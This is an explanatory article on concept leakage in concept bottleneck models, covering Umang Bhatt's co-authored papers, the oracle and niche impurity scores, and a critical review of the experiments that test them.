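# Umang Bhatt and the measurement of concept leakage in interpretable models

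## Concept leakage and Umang Bhatt's work on it

Some neural networks explain their answers through concepts, which are properties of an input that people have named and the model learns to recognise, such as "black wings" in a photograph of a bird. Concept leakage occurs when the model's encoding of a concept holds information beyond the concept's true value. The explanation can then differ from the model's actual reasoning. For example, the model may appear to have classified the bird by its black wings when the number representing "black wings" also encoded other facts about the photograph that affected the answer.

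Umang Bhatt, an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge who studies when people can trust AI systems, co-wrote two papers on concept leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported the problem, and Bhatt is one of its three equal first authors, with Andrei Margeloiu and Matthew Ashman. *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) proposed two scores to measure it, the oracle impurity score and the niche impurity score. Bhatt is fifth of that paper's seven authors, and Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, Pietro Barbiero and Zohreh Shams are its equal first authors. The paper does not include a statement of who did what.

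Bhatt's own thesis abstract, slides and website do not identify any particular idea, experiment or formula in the two concept papers as his. The abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), describes an interview study of how practitioners use explanations, two explanation methods, and an algorithm that learns which kind of help to offer a given decision-maker, but does not mention concept models. His slides of the same title, arranged by the thesis's chapters, include neither concept paper. The publication list on his website, *Research*, includes the 2021 paper as a contribution to a workshop on responsible AI and omits the 2023 one, but he warns there that he does not maintain the list regularly. He was joint lead author of the first paper and a co-author of the second.

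### How a concept bottleneck model works

Both papers deal with the concept bottleneck model (CBM), a network that predicts concepts from the input and then predicts its answer from those concepts. The idea is older, but later work examines the form that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave it in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Given a photograph of a bird, the first half of the network, the concept encoder *g*, outputs one number per concept, such as 0.95 for "black wings", 0.02 for "red wings" and 0.88 for "hooked beak". The second half, the label predictor *f*, receives only these numbers and outputs a species. The answer for an input *x* is therefore *f*(*g*(*x*)).

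A concept representation is the number (in some models a vector) that the network uses to encode one concept for one input. A hard CBM passes on 0 or 1, a soft CBM passes on a probability, and a logit CBM passes on the unbounded score from which a soft CBM would compute that probability.

Koh and colleagues tried the design on two tasks. One was to tell 200 bird species apart in 11,788 photographs, with 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts. The other was to grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from 36,369 X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists themselves use, among them bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. They compared three ways of training the two halves:

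- **Independent.** The encoder learns to predict the true concepts from the input, and the label predictor learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. The predictor receives the encoder's output only at test time.
- **Sequential.** The encoder learns in the same way. The label predictor then learns from the encoder's predictions instead of the true concepts.
- **Joint.** Both halves learn at once, by minimising the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts.

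The weight λ sets how much the concepts matter in joint training. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network trained without concepts, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches the sequential model. The bottleneck caused little loss of accuracy. On the X-rays, graded from 0 to 3, the joint model had a root mean square error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, it misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

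A CBM also permits interventions. If a radiologist sees that a bone spur predicted by the model is an image artefact, she can correct the predicted value, and the label predictor updates its output. When Koh and colleagues simulated this on the X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Interventions make sense only if the model's version of a concept matches the real one. Koh and colleagues proposed checking this by concept accuracy, which measures how often the encoder gets concepts right. But when they replaced the label predictor with a simpler, linear one, interventions helped less, even though task and concept accuracy before intervention stayed about the same. They concluded that the two accuracies are not enough to tell how well interventions will work.

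### The evidence from knee X-rays

Accuracy can miss leakage because it depends only on which side of a threshold a number falls. Suppose an encoder gives 0.91 to every black-winged crow and 0.97 to every black-winged cormorant. Both values count as "yes", so the encoder scores perfectly on "black wings", but the label predictor can still use the difference between them to distinguish the two species.

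Attempts to detect leakage often use two quantities. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well a predictor separates cases that have a property from cases that lack it, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) use mutual information to define leakage, whether the surplus information is about other concepts or the final answer.

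For their main test, Margeloiu and colleagues trained CBMs on the knee X-rays, using one of the ten concepts at a time in the bottleneck. They compared these models with a "concept oracle", a label predictor that receives the true value of the same concept. They averaged each result over five random starts, with standard deviations below 0.01.

| Model | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten concepts |
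|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent CBM | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint models beat the oracle by a wide margin on every concept. The lowest squared error achievable from a concept's value alone comes from predicting the average grade of the knees that share that value, and the oracle can learn those averages. An encoder that passed on only its estimate of the concept could at best match the oracle. The extra accuracy must come from other information in the X-ray, which can reach the label predictor only through the single number in the bottleneck.

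The tenth concept is the clearest case. Predicting from its true value alone gives an error of 0.80, but the joint model that is supposed to use only that concept has an error of 0.44, close to the 0.42 of the joint model with all ten. Margeloiu and colleagues write that "there is no concept bottleneck".

Margeloiu and colleagues attributed the effect to joint training, which rewards the encoder for anything that improves the final answer. They acknowledged that the size of the effect depends on λ, and they kept the values that Koh and colleagues had chosen. Independent and sequential training do not reward the encoder in this way, and Margeloiu and colleagues judged the errors of those models similar to the oracle's. They suggested that independent training might be the only mode that achieves what CBMs are meant to do. The sequential figures are a little less reassuring, since the error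 is below the oracle's for nine of the ten concepts and equal to it for the other. For the sixth concept, the error is 0.61 against the oracle's 0.70, a gap far larger than the variation between random starts.

On the bird data, Margeloiu and colleagues also used Integrated Gradients, a method that assigns each input of a network a share of its output, to rate how much each concept mattered to the label predictor. They then checked how closely each CBM's ratings tracked the oracle's. The agreement (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 for the sequential model and only 0.24 for the joint one, so a user who relied on the joint model's ratings would get a poor picture of which concepts really determine the species.

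They also made saliency maps, images that mark the pixels with the most influence on an output, to see where in a photograph the encoder found each concept. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the entire bird. For "leg color", none of the three saliency methods they tried picked out the leg. Margeloiu and colleagues doubted how much this proves, because they believed existing saliency methods may be ill-equipped for concept bottlenecks.

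Another reason for caution is that the independent models produced the same kind of map, although their training doesn't reward the encoder for including extra information about the answer in its concept predictions. The bird labels may partly explain this. Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same concept values by majority vote, so an encoder can get "leg color" right by recognising the whole bird. The maps cast doubt on what the encoder has learned, but the X-ray errors are much better evidence of leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* later followed up on the maps with three metrics for whether a concept predictor uses the relevant parts of the input.

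In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) describe recent CBMs that still bypass the concept bottleneck entirely.

### Leakage without joint training

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) credited Margeloiu and colleagues with showing that concept representations encode more than the concepts, then argued that joint training is not the only cause. They trained a sequential CBM to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, using images with no fours or fives and only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts are false for every image, so a predictor given their true values should be right 50% of the time, but the CBM's predictor was right 69% of the time.

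Soft representations explain the leakage. The probability that an image shows a four depends on how far the image lies from the encoder's boundary between fours and everything else. A one and a nine are both "not four", but they lie at different distances from that boundary, so the probabilities preserve some of the layout of the data, which the label predictor learns to use. The encoder preserves this information without being trained to do so, which may also explain why the sequential models slightly outperformed the oracle on the X-rays.

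Mahinpei and colleagues then tested whether one concept's representation predicts another concept. They generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts and set the answer to "yes" when at least two were true. One of their jointly trained CBMs had only two of the concepts in its bottleneck, an incomplete concept set that does not suffice to determine the answer. The CBM reached an AUC of 0.999, while a predictor given the true values of those two concepts reached 0.875, the theoretical maximum from those values because the answer depends on the third concept whenever the two disagree.

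They tried to predict each concept from each unit of the bottleneck to find out where the missing concept was encoded. A pure unit should predict its own concept with an AUC near 1 and the others with an AUC near 0.5. In the model with the missing concept, each of the two units predicted that concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Units were also impure in a model that had all three concepts, where they predicted concepts other than their own with AUCs above 0.6.

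The oracle impurity score started from this test, as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge. The test was informal, and it works only when the concepts are independent, because an AUC of 0.5 is the right expectation only in that case. Concepts in real data are rarely independent. If most birds with black wings also have black tails, even the true value of "black wings" predicts "black tail" well above chance, so a high AUC doesn't indicate leakage.

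### Why existing measures fell short

In 2023, researchers mostly compared models by accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues showed how much this can miss. They trained two CBMs on the three-concept data, identical except that one passed on probabilities and the other logits. The two models had almost the same concept accuracy, and both had near-perfect task accuracy. But the logit model's representations of the three concepts were correlated with one another, even though the concepts were uncorrelated in the data.

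Correlation is not a sufficient check either, because two uncorrelated variables can still share a good deal of mutual information. Mahinpei and colleagues examined concept whitening, a technique that ties each concept to one direction in a network's internal space and removes correlations between the directions. The trained model met all the purity criteria set by the technique's inventors, but any of three concepts could still be predicted from any of the representations.

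A richer stock of measures existed in disentanglement learning, a neighbouring field whose methods aim to learn representations in which each part tracks one separate factor of variation in the data, such as the shape, size or position of an object. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argued that these measures do not carry over, because they take four things for granted that fail for concept models:

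1. Each concept has a single number as its representation. In concept whitening it can be a whole array of activations.
2. Small differences within a continuous value are harmless. The measures make this assumption in effect, since they fail to register impurities that a model hides there, like the second decimal place in the crow example.
3. The researcher has a workable procedure for generating samples from chosen concept values. Some of the measures need one, and real-world datasets rarely come with it.
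4. Dependence between concepts is a defect. In the bird data the true concept labels are themselves highly correlated, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would lose marks.

The fourth assumption causes the most problems in practice, because it penalises a model for accurately reproducing real correlations. A usable measure has to separate the correlations a model adds from those already in the true labels.

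## Computing the oracle and niche impurity scores

The oracle impurity score (OIS) and the niche impurity score (NIS) both measure how well a model's concept representations predict the true values of the labelled concepts. The OIS tests one representation at a time and subtracts the predictive power that the true labels already have, while the NIS tests groups of representations together without subtracting a baseline. Both scores require a trained model and a test set with concept labels, but not labels for the final answer.

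### The oracle impurity score

For a model with *k* concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compute the OIS in five steps:

1. Run the test inputs through the concept encoder and record the *k* representations of each input. Split these records into 80% for training and 20% for evaluation.
2. For every pair of concepts *i* and *j*, train a small helper network to predict the true value of concept *j* from representation *i* alone. The helper has one hidden layer of 32 units and trains for 25 passes over the data.
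3. Measure each helper's AUC on the remaining 20% and enter it in row *i*, column *j* of a *k*-by-*k* table, the purity matrix. The diagonal then shows how well each representation predicts its own concept, and the other entries show how well it predicts the rest.
4. Build a second matrix in the same way, with the true labels in place of the representations. This oracle matrix shows how well the concepts predict one another in the data.
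5. Subtract one matrix from the other and compute

OIS = (2/*k*) × ‖purity matrix − oracle matrix‖

The bars denote the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An AUC normally lies between 0.5 and 1, so no entry of the difference can be larger than 0.5, and the norm of a *k*-by-*k* difference matrix cannot exceed *k*/2. Multiplying by 2/*k* therefore gives a score between 0 and 1. The OIS is twice the root-mean-square difference between the two matrices, so a score of 0.1 means that the AUCs typically differ by about 0.05.

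The oracle matrix allows the score to handle correlated concepts. Suppose the true value of "black wings" predicts "black tail" with an AUC of 0.80, and the model's representation of "black wings" predicts it with an AUC of 0.83. The difference is 0.03, whereas it would have been 0.33 against a fixed baseline of 0.5.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use the AUC as a proxy for mutual information because it is easier to compute, has fixed bounds and works for vector representations. For a concept with more than two values, they suggest averaging the AUCs for distinguishing each value from all the others.

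#### An example with two concepts

For a model with two independent concepts, each true label predicts itself perfectly and the other at chance, so the oracle matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The table compares three possible models with this matrix.

| | Representation 1 predicts concept 1 | Representation 1 predicts concept 2 | Representation 2 predicts concept 1 | Representation 2 predicts concept 2 | OIS |
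|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | – |
| Surplus information | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Missing information | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Swapped concepts | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the model with surplus information, representation 1 leaks concept 2. One entry differs by 0.4, the norm is √(0.4²) = 0.4, and the factor 2/*k* is 1, so the OIS is 0.4. In the model with missing information, nothing leaks, but representation 1 barely captures its own concept. That entry differs by −0.4, but squaring removes the minus sign, so the OIS is again 0.4.

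The score therefore mixes leakage with inaccuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues intended this, since they describe the quantity as undesired information "that is encoded, or lacking". Inspecting the difference matrix before taking the norm can separate the two. Positive entries off the diagonal indicate surplus information about other concepts, and negative entries on the diagonal indicate a poorly learned concept.

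The OIS also depends on the number of concepts. If the same single excess of 0.4 occurs in a model with ten concepts, the OIS is (2/10) × 0.4 = 0.08. A model can therefore have a low score even if one representation leaks badly, as long as many others are clean. Squaring counteracts this by giving larger excesses more weight, so one excess of 0.4 counts as much as sixteen of 0.1.

#### Models trained without concept labels

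Some models learn their own concepts, so nobody knows in advance which representation corresponds to which human-named concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues match them greedily. They train a helper for every combination of concept and representation, pair the concept and representation with the highest AUC, remove both, and repeat until every concept is matched. The model must have at least as many representations as there are concepts, and the test set still needs concept labels. A greedy procedure can miss the best overall matching, because an early pairing may leave another concept with a poor match.

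Most of the computation for the OIS goes into training helper networks, whose number grows with the square of the number of concepts. For the 112 bird attributes that Koh and colleagues used, the purity matrix alone has 12,544 entries, and each entry requires training a separate network.

### The niche impurity score

Two representations can reveal a concept together even when neither reveals it alone. Suppose one encodes a random yes or no, and the other encodes whether that value matches the true value of "hooked beak". Neither is informative about the concept by itself, but together they determine it exactly. The OIS would miss this because it examines representations one at a time. The NIS is meant to catch such cases.

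The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the absolute Pearson correlation between every representation and every true concept. This measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, from 0 for not at all to 1 for exactly. If a representation is a vector, use the highest correlation among its components.
2. Choose a threshold β between 0 and 1. The niche of a concept consists of all representations whose correlation with that concept is above β.
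3. Predict the concept from the representations outside its niche. The AUC of this prediction is the concept's niche impurity, NI.
4. Average the niche impurity over all concepts, repeat for β = 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, and average over β:

NIS = ∫₀¹ (1/*k*) Σᵢ NIᵢ(β) dβ

An NIS of 0.5 means that representations outside the niche predict the concepts no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that they predict every concept perfectly. The formal definition allows scores from 0 to 1, but useful values lie between 0.5 and 1. The NIS takes less computation than the OIS because a single network, with two hidden layers of 20 units, predicts all the concepts from all the representations.

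#### Which representations to mask

The published definition of niche impurity contains a contradiction. In the formula, the classifier receives the representations outside the niche, which matches the stated aim of measuring what they can predict. But in the sentence explaining the notation, the classifier results from masking the representations outside the niche. That would leave only the representations inside it, and the score would then reward leakage and penalise good concepts.

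The steps above follow the formula and the stated aim by masking the niche and predicting from the rest. Two other sources support this reading. The niche impurity function in Kazhdan's code library, *concept based xai* (2022), sets the representations inside the niche to zero and predicts from those outside. Kazhdan co-authored the 2023 paper, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used his library for evaluation metrics, though the public version may not be the exact code behind their results. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) also restrict the classifier to representations outside the niche when they restate the formula in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*.

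Anyone who reuses the library should check it against the definition first. By default, it forms niches by mutual information instead of correlation. For some networks, it also converts predictions to yes or no before computing the AUC, which discards the differences in confidence that an AUC normally uses.

The library's function does not retrain the classifier after masking, so it may understate leakage. If the representation of "black wings" predicts black wings perfectly, a classifier trained on the whole bottleneck may not learn to use three other representations that also contain the information. Once the function sets the "black wings" representation to zero, the classifier may do badly even though a newly trained one would succeed.

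#### No correction for the true labels

The NIS has no counterpart to the oracle matrix. If the true values of other concepts predict "black tail", even perfectly clean representations of those concepts predict it too, and the NIS rises above 0.5 whenever they fall outside the niche. Raising β makes this more likely because fewer representations remain in the niche. A high NIS may therefore reflect the data rather than the model. A researcher could distinguish the two by computing the NIS of the true labels and comparing it with the model's.

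A concept's own representation can also fall outside its niche. Suppose every representation is a normally distributed score centred on zero, its concept is true exactly when the score is positive, and all the concepts are independent. Each score predicts its own concept perfectly and contains nothing about the others, so the OIS is 0. But the correlation between a score and its concept is only 0.80. At any β above that, the score counts as outside the niche and predicts its own concept with an AUC of 1. The niche impurity is therefore 1 instead of 0.5 for about a fifth of the thresholds, and the NIS is about 0.6 even though there is no leakage. This problem is more likely to affect logit CBMs than soft ones, because their scores can spread widely on either side of zero.

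Parisini and colleagues later judged the NIS unsuitable as a measure of leakage in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025).

### A test on hand-made representations

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested both scores on representations they had built themselves, so they already knew which ones were impure. They generated 3,000 samples with five yes-or-no concepts. Each concept had its own hidden, normally distributed variable and was true when that variable was at or above zero. They gave each pair of hidden variables a correlation of 0.25 to imitate the dependence between real concepts.

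They then made two sets of soft representations. In the pure set, they replaced each true concept with a random number between 0.95 and 1, and each false one with a random number between 0 and 0.05. The position within the range carried no information. For the impure set, they divided each range into 16 equal slots, one for every combination of the other four concepts, and drew the number from the matching slot, so a single number encoded all five concepts. A value of 0.951, for example, would mean that the concept was true and the other four were false. Both sets had perfect concept accuracy.

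They compared the OIS and NIS with four measures from disentanglement learning:

- **SAP** takes the two representations that best predict a concept and measures the gap between them.
- **MIG** (mutual information gap) measures the same gap in terms of mutual information.
- **R⁴** extends SAP with non-linear predictors, and also checks how well the concept predicts the representation.
- **DCI disentanglement** measures whether each representation is important for only one concept.

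| Measure | Better when | Pure set (%) | Impure set (%) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OIS | lower | 4.69 | 22.58 | 0.00007 |
| NIS | lower | 66.25 | 72.36 | 0.003 |
| SAP | higher | 48.74 | 48.83 | 0.79 |
| MIG | higher | 99.93 | 99.93 | 0.93 |
| R⁴ | higher | 99.95 | 99.95 | 0.98 |
| DCI disentanglement | higher | 99.99 | 99.50 | 0.000000004 |

The OIS separated the two sets clearly, and the NIS did so by a smaller margin. Of the other four measures, only DCI changed by a statistically significant amount, and the impure set still scored 99.5% on it.

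The result for MIG depends partly on how Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues computed it. They estimated mutual information with a 20-bin histogram and suggested that MIG had failed because such estimates are sensitive to their settings. The representations run from 0 to 1, so each bin is about 0.05 wide, the same width as the range that contains all 16 slots. Nearly all the hidden information therefore fell inside one bin, where the histogram could not detect it. A finer histogram might have detected it. The test is good evidence against MIG with these common settings, but weaker evidence against the idea behind MIG.

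#### How much of the impurity the scores found

The pure set should have an OIS of 0, because its representations contain exactly the same information as the true labels. The measured 4.69% comes from the randomness of training and evaluating the helpers, so an OIS of a few percent does not by itself show impurity.

The OIS of the impure set is much lower than it should be. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues do not give the score that perfect helpers would produce, but it follows from the way they built the data. Two normal variables with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 0.58 for ρ = 0.25. Each concept is true half the time, so one true label also predicts another with an AUC of 0.58. A perfect helper could read all five concepts from any impure representation and would reach an AUC of 1 everywhere. The five diagonal entries would match the oracle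 matrix, and the other 20 would exceed it by 0.42:

OIS = (2/5) × √(20 × 0.42²) ≈ 0.75

The measured score of 22.58% is less than a third of that. If the excess was spread evenly over the 20 entries, the helpers predicted the other concepts with an AUC of about 0.71 instead of 1. This is probably because the slots are only about 0.003 wide. For one of the four hidden concepts, the correct prediction flips from each slot to the next, and a network with 32 hidden units and 25 passes over the data will not easily learn a pattern that changes so quickly.

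A similar calculation for the NIS shows the effect of the missing baseline. The correlation between any two true concepts is about 0.16. At thresholds below that, the niche contains every representation and the AUC is 0.5. Above it, the niche contains only the concept's own representation, and the true values of the other four concepts predict the fifth with an AUC of about 0.65. Averaging over β gives the pure set an expected NIS of about 63%, close to the measured 66.25%. Almost all of the pure set's apparent impurity comes from real correlations between the concepts. Perfect prediction from the impure set would give about 92%, compared with the measured 72.36%.

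#### Does the size of the helper matter?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had tested whether their results depended on the helper networks. They used a version of dSprites, a dataset of small images that each show a square, an ellipse or a heart, in which the concepts were independent. They computed both scores for one soft CBM and one logit CBM while varying the number of units in the helpers' hidden layers. The OIS was nearly constant from 32 units upwards and the NIS from 16, so they concluded that the scores can be computed without tuning the helpers.

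This result is compatible with the large shortfall on the hand-made data. A trained encoder probably leaks information more smoothly than the hand-made data, whose 16 narrow slots are closer to a worst case. In the digit experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the leaked information lay in an image's distance from the encoder's boundary, which changes gradually and is easier for a small network to use.

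The dSprites check covered only one dataset and varied the size of the helpers but not how long they trained. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also did not know the true amount of impurity in those models, so the scores could have levelled off below it. A model's own label predictor may also extract more than a helper can. In most of the dSprites experiments, the label predictor had two hidden layers of 64 units and trained together with the encoder for 100 passes, which gave them time to develop a shared code. A low OIS therefore means that a small, briefly trained network extracted little surplus information, and scores from different studies are comparable only if the helpers and their training were the same.

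## Using the scores to compare models and judge interventions

Nobody knows how much impurity a trained model really contains, so trained models are a harder test for the scores than hand-made representations. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared models that they expected to differ, using three datasets in which they could adjust how strongly the concepts depended on one another:

- **TabularToy** extends the three-concept data of Mahinpei and colleagues. Each sample consists of seven numbers computed from three hidden variables, and each concept is true when its hidden variable is positive. At a correlation of 0.9 between the hidden variables, any two concepts agree in about 86% of samples.
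- **dSprites** has about 32,000 images and eight classes. One of its five yes-or-no concepts is whether the shape is a square or an ellipse rather than a heart. The others are whether its size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position lie in the lower half of their ranges.
- **3dshapes** has colour images of a solid object. Its six concepts come from the colours of the floor, wall and object, and from the object's size, shape and orientation.

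They made the concepts in the image datasets dependent by restricting which combinations could occur. In the first step, each shape could appear in only half the sizes, drawn at random from a range that favoured small sizes for squares and ellipses and large sizes for hearts. Each further step linked the next pair of properties in the same way.

The concepts fully determine the answer in all three datasets, so a CBM can succeed without any surplus information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained their CBMs jointly and averaged the main results over five random starts. The weight that balances the two errors in joint training was 0.1 for TabularToy and 10 for the image datasets, so scores on TabularToy and dSprites are not directly comparable.

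### Which encoding leaks more?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared soft CBMs with logit CBMs. They also compared two versions of concept whitening, one that kept each concept's whole activation map and one that reduced the map to a single number. The logit CBMs and the whole-map version were generally more impure than their counterparts. Both can carry more surplus information, because logits are unbounded and a whole map retains details that the reduction discards.

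The OIS detected a difference between soft and logit CBMs on 3dshapes, but the NIS did not. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggested that this harder task forces both models to spread information about concepts across the whole bottleneck.

The NIS is also weaker evidence on the other two datasets, because logits can raise it without leakage. Parisini and colleagues later confirmed the OIS ranking in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, using measures based on mutual information. Logit CBMs leaked more than soft ones even with the best choice of λ.

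### Is the network too small?

A small label predictor may not be able to combine the concepts into the right answer, and joint training then rewards an encoder that does some of the combining. To test the effect of size, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained CBMs on TabularToy with independent concepts, varying the number of hidden units in one half of the model and keeping the other half at two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units.

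The OIS rose and concept accuracy fell as either the encoder or the label predictor became smaller. Shrinking the encoder raised the OIS considerably more than shrinking the label predictor did. The researchers concluded that the scores can help designers choose architectures that are less prone to impurity.

However, the OIS also rises when a representation predicts its own concept poorly, and the fall in concept accuracy suggests that this happened here. If three independent representations each predicted their own concept with an AUC of 0.8, the OIS would be about 0.23 even without leakage.

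The capacity experiment used only the overall OIS, so it does not establish how much of the increase was leakage. Separating the two parts of the score would show this. Parveen and Zia (2026), in *Certified, Not Explained*, separated them for a CBM that assesses lung nodules and found differences that the overall score had missed.

The evidence on small label predictors is now stronger. Parisini and colleagues gave CBMs a linear label predictor and a task that no linear function of the concepts could solve. Leakage was higher than on a linear task in seven of nine comparisons. Their measures do not count poor concept learning as leakage.

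### Has the model learned a shortcut?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues created one in dSprites by changing the background of a random 75% of the training images to a shade determined by the class. The shade was 0.1 times the class number, where 0 is black and 1 is white. They then trained two identical CBMs, one on the altered training set and one on the original.

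The model trained with the shortcut had higher task accuracy than the other model on validation data, and similar concept accuracy. On clean test images, both models still predicted the concepts well, but the model trained with the shortcut struggled to predict the class. This would be surprising if its label predictor used only the concepts, because the concepts determine the class. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conjectured that its concept representations also encoded the background shade, and they took its higher OIS and NIS as confirmation.

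The scores support this explanation only indirectly. The published version of the paper by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues specifies that they come from clean images. Those images all have the same background, so its shade cannot cause differences between their representations, and the extra impurity must have another immediate source. Perhaps the encoder had learned to put class information into its concept values and continued to do so from the shape alone. Each class fixes three of the five concepts, so class information would also be information about other concepts.

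The test also does not show whether the scores can serve as an early warning. A user with clean, labelled test images would already notice the fall in task accuracy, and could then use the scores to help locate the fault in the bottleneck. If the user had only shaded images, they would need to know how the scores behave on those.

A low score also does not rule out a shortcut. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman and colleagues distinguish leakage from a failure of locality, in which a concept predictor responds to parts of the input that are irrelevant to the concept. For example, a predictor might recognise "red fruit" by the bowl that usually holds the fruit. Its output could still be a yes or no with no surplus information, in which case the impurity scores would not detect the shortcut.

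### Is it safe to intervene?

Leakage can make an intervention harmful because setting a concept's value also overwrites whatever else its representation encodes. Suppose a logit CBM gives "small" a value of 2 for small shapes on the left and 4 for small shapes on the right. If a user confirms that a shape on the left is small and the intervention sets the value to 4, the label predictor will treat the shape as if it were on the right. The prediction can get worse even though the concept was correct before and after.

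Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this on dSprites with independent concepts, using a soft and a logit CBM that had fairly similar task and concept accuracy. They replaced the predicted values of randomly chosen concepts with correct ones. For the soft CBM, they inserted the true 0 or 1. A logit has no natural true value, so for the logit CBM they followed Koh and colleagues and used the 5th percentile of the concept's logits for "no" and the 95th for "yes".

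The interventions raised the soft CBM's task accuracy and significantly lowered the logit CBM's. The logit CBM had been the more accurate model before the interventions, but its OIS and NIS were both considerably higher. In this case, the scores were a better guide than accuracy to how the models would respond to interventions.

The two models also differed in how the interventions worked, which could have caused the result. As a control, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two logit CBMs with encoders of the same size but different label predictors, one with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units and the other with 8 and 4. The model with the larger predictor had about 4% higher task accuracy, and concept accuracy was similar. Interventions helped this model and harmed the one with the smaller predictor, which again had considerably higher impurity scores.

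The control shows that the percentile method does not always cause harm, but it does not rule out causes other than impurity. A label predictor with so few units might predict labels poorly even when it receives correct concepts. Training the same small predictor on the true concept values would have shown how accurate it could be.

Parisini and colleagues included such a baseline when they compared two logit CBMs on dSprites that differed only in λ. Both had a task accuracy of 0.965. After every concept was corrected, the model with the higher λ matched the baseline, while the other fell 0.139 below it. This comparison makes leakage a more convincing explanation because both models had the same encoding and predictor size.

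The 2023 experiments compared only two pairs of models. In both pairs, interventions harmed the model with the higher scores, but this does not establish a score below which interventions are safe. Later work also weakens the link between impurity and harm. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage does not necessarily prevent useful interventions. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues found that training a model to perform well when all its concepts are corrected does not reliably prevent harm when a user corrects only some of them.

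The more direct test is to simulate interventions, including partial ones, on data with known concepts and answers. The impurity scores can help explain a failure, or serve as a rough warning when answer labels are unavailable. Galliamov and colleagues report both impurity scores and intervention results for their models.

### Does more supervision give purer concepts?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested whether models learn purer concepts when their training data include concept labels, as one might expect. They compared soft CBMs and the reduced version of concept whitening, which had been the purer variants, with models that never receive such labels. These other models had as many representations as there were concepts, and the researchers matched representations to concepts by predictive power.

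| Models | Guidance during training | OIS | NIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft CBM | Concept labels and answers | Lowest | Lowest |
| Concept whitening | Concept labels and answers | As high as unsupervised methods, or higher | Lower than disentanglement models |
| Completeness-aware concept discovery (CCD), self-explaining neural network (SENN) | Answers only | Higher than some disentanglement models; CCD lower than SENN | CCD lower than SENN |
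| Ada-GVAE, Ada-MLVAE (weakly supervised disentanglement) | Pairs of images that share at least one property | Sometimes higher than unsupervised disentanglement | Lower than unsupervised disentanglement |
| VAE, β-VAE (unsupervised disentanglement) | Images only | Sometimes lower than weakly supervised disentanglement | Higher than weakly supervised disentanglement |

Taken together, each of these models' representations predicted the answer about as well as the others' did. Only the image experiments included the disentanglement models.

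Concept whitening is the most informative case because it receives concept labels, yet its individual representations were no purer than those of unsupervised methods. This result supports the paper's conclusion that supervision alone may not be enough for pure concepts. It does not show which feature of concept whitening caused the impurity, because its network had different layers from the CBM's and its training used the concept labels only once every 20 batches.

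For models trained without concept labels, a high OIS often has little to do with leakage. A model whose representations contained no information would have an OIS of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 on five independent concepts, because every representation would fail to predict its own concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledged that the individual representations of CCD and SENN did not correspond well to the labelled concepts, which is unsurprising because these models were trained without the labels.

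The NIS has the opposite weakness, since the same uninformative model would score 0.5, as if it were perfectly pure. This helps to explain the apparent advantage of the weakly supervised disentanglement models. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a network to predict each concept from all of a model's representations, and it did worse on average for the weakly supervised models than for the unsupervised ones. The weakly supervised models therefore had lower NIS at least partly because their representations contained less information about the concepts. A user who compares models by NIS should also check how well the complete bottleneck predicts each concept.

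When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues repeated the comparison with strongly correlated concepts, the ranking of the methods stayed the same under both scores. They concluded that the scores are robust to concept correlations. But the NIS has no correction for the true labels, so its values may have changed even though the ranking did not. The result supports ranking models on a single dataset, but not comparing models' NIS values across datasets whose concepts are correlated to different degrees.

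## Choosing a leakage measure and deciding whether leakage is harmful

Because the OIS does not use the final answer, it cannot directly measure concepts-task leakage, which is surplus information about the answer. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini and colleagues proposed separate scores for concepts-task and interconcept leakage and tested them against the OIS and NIS.

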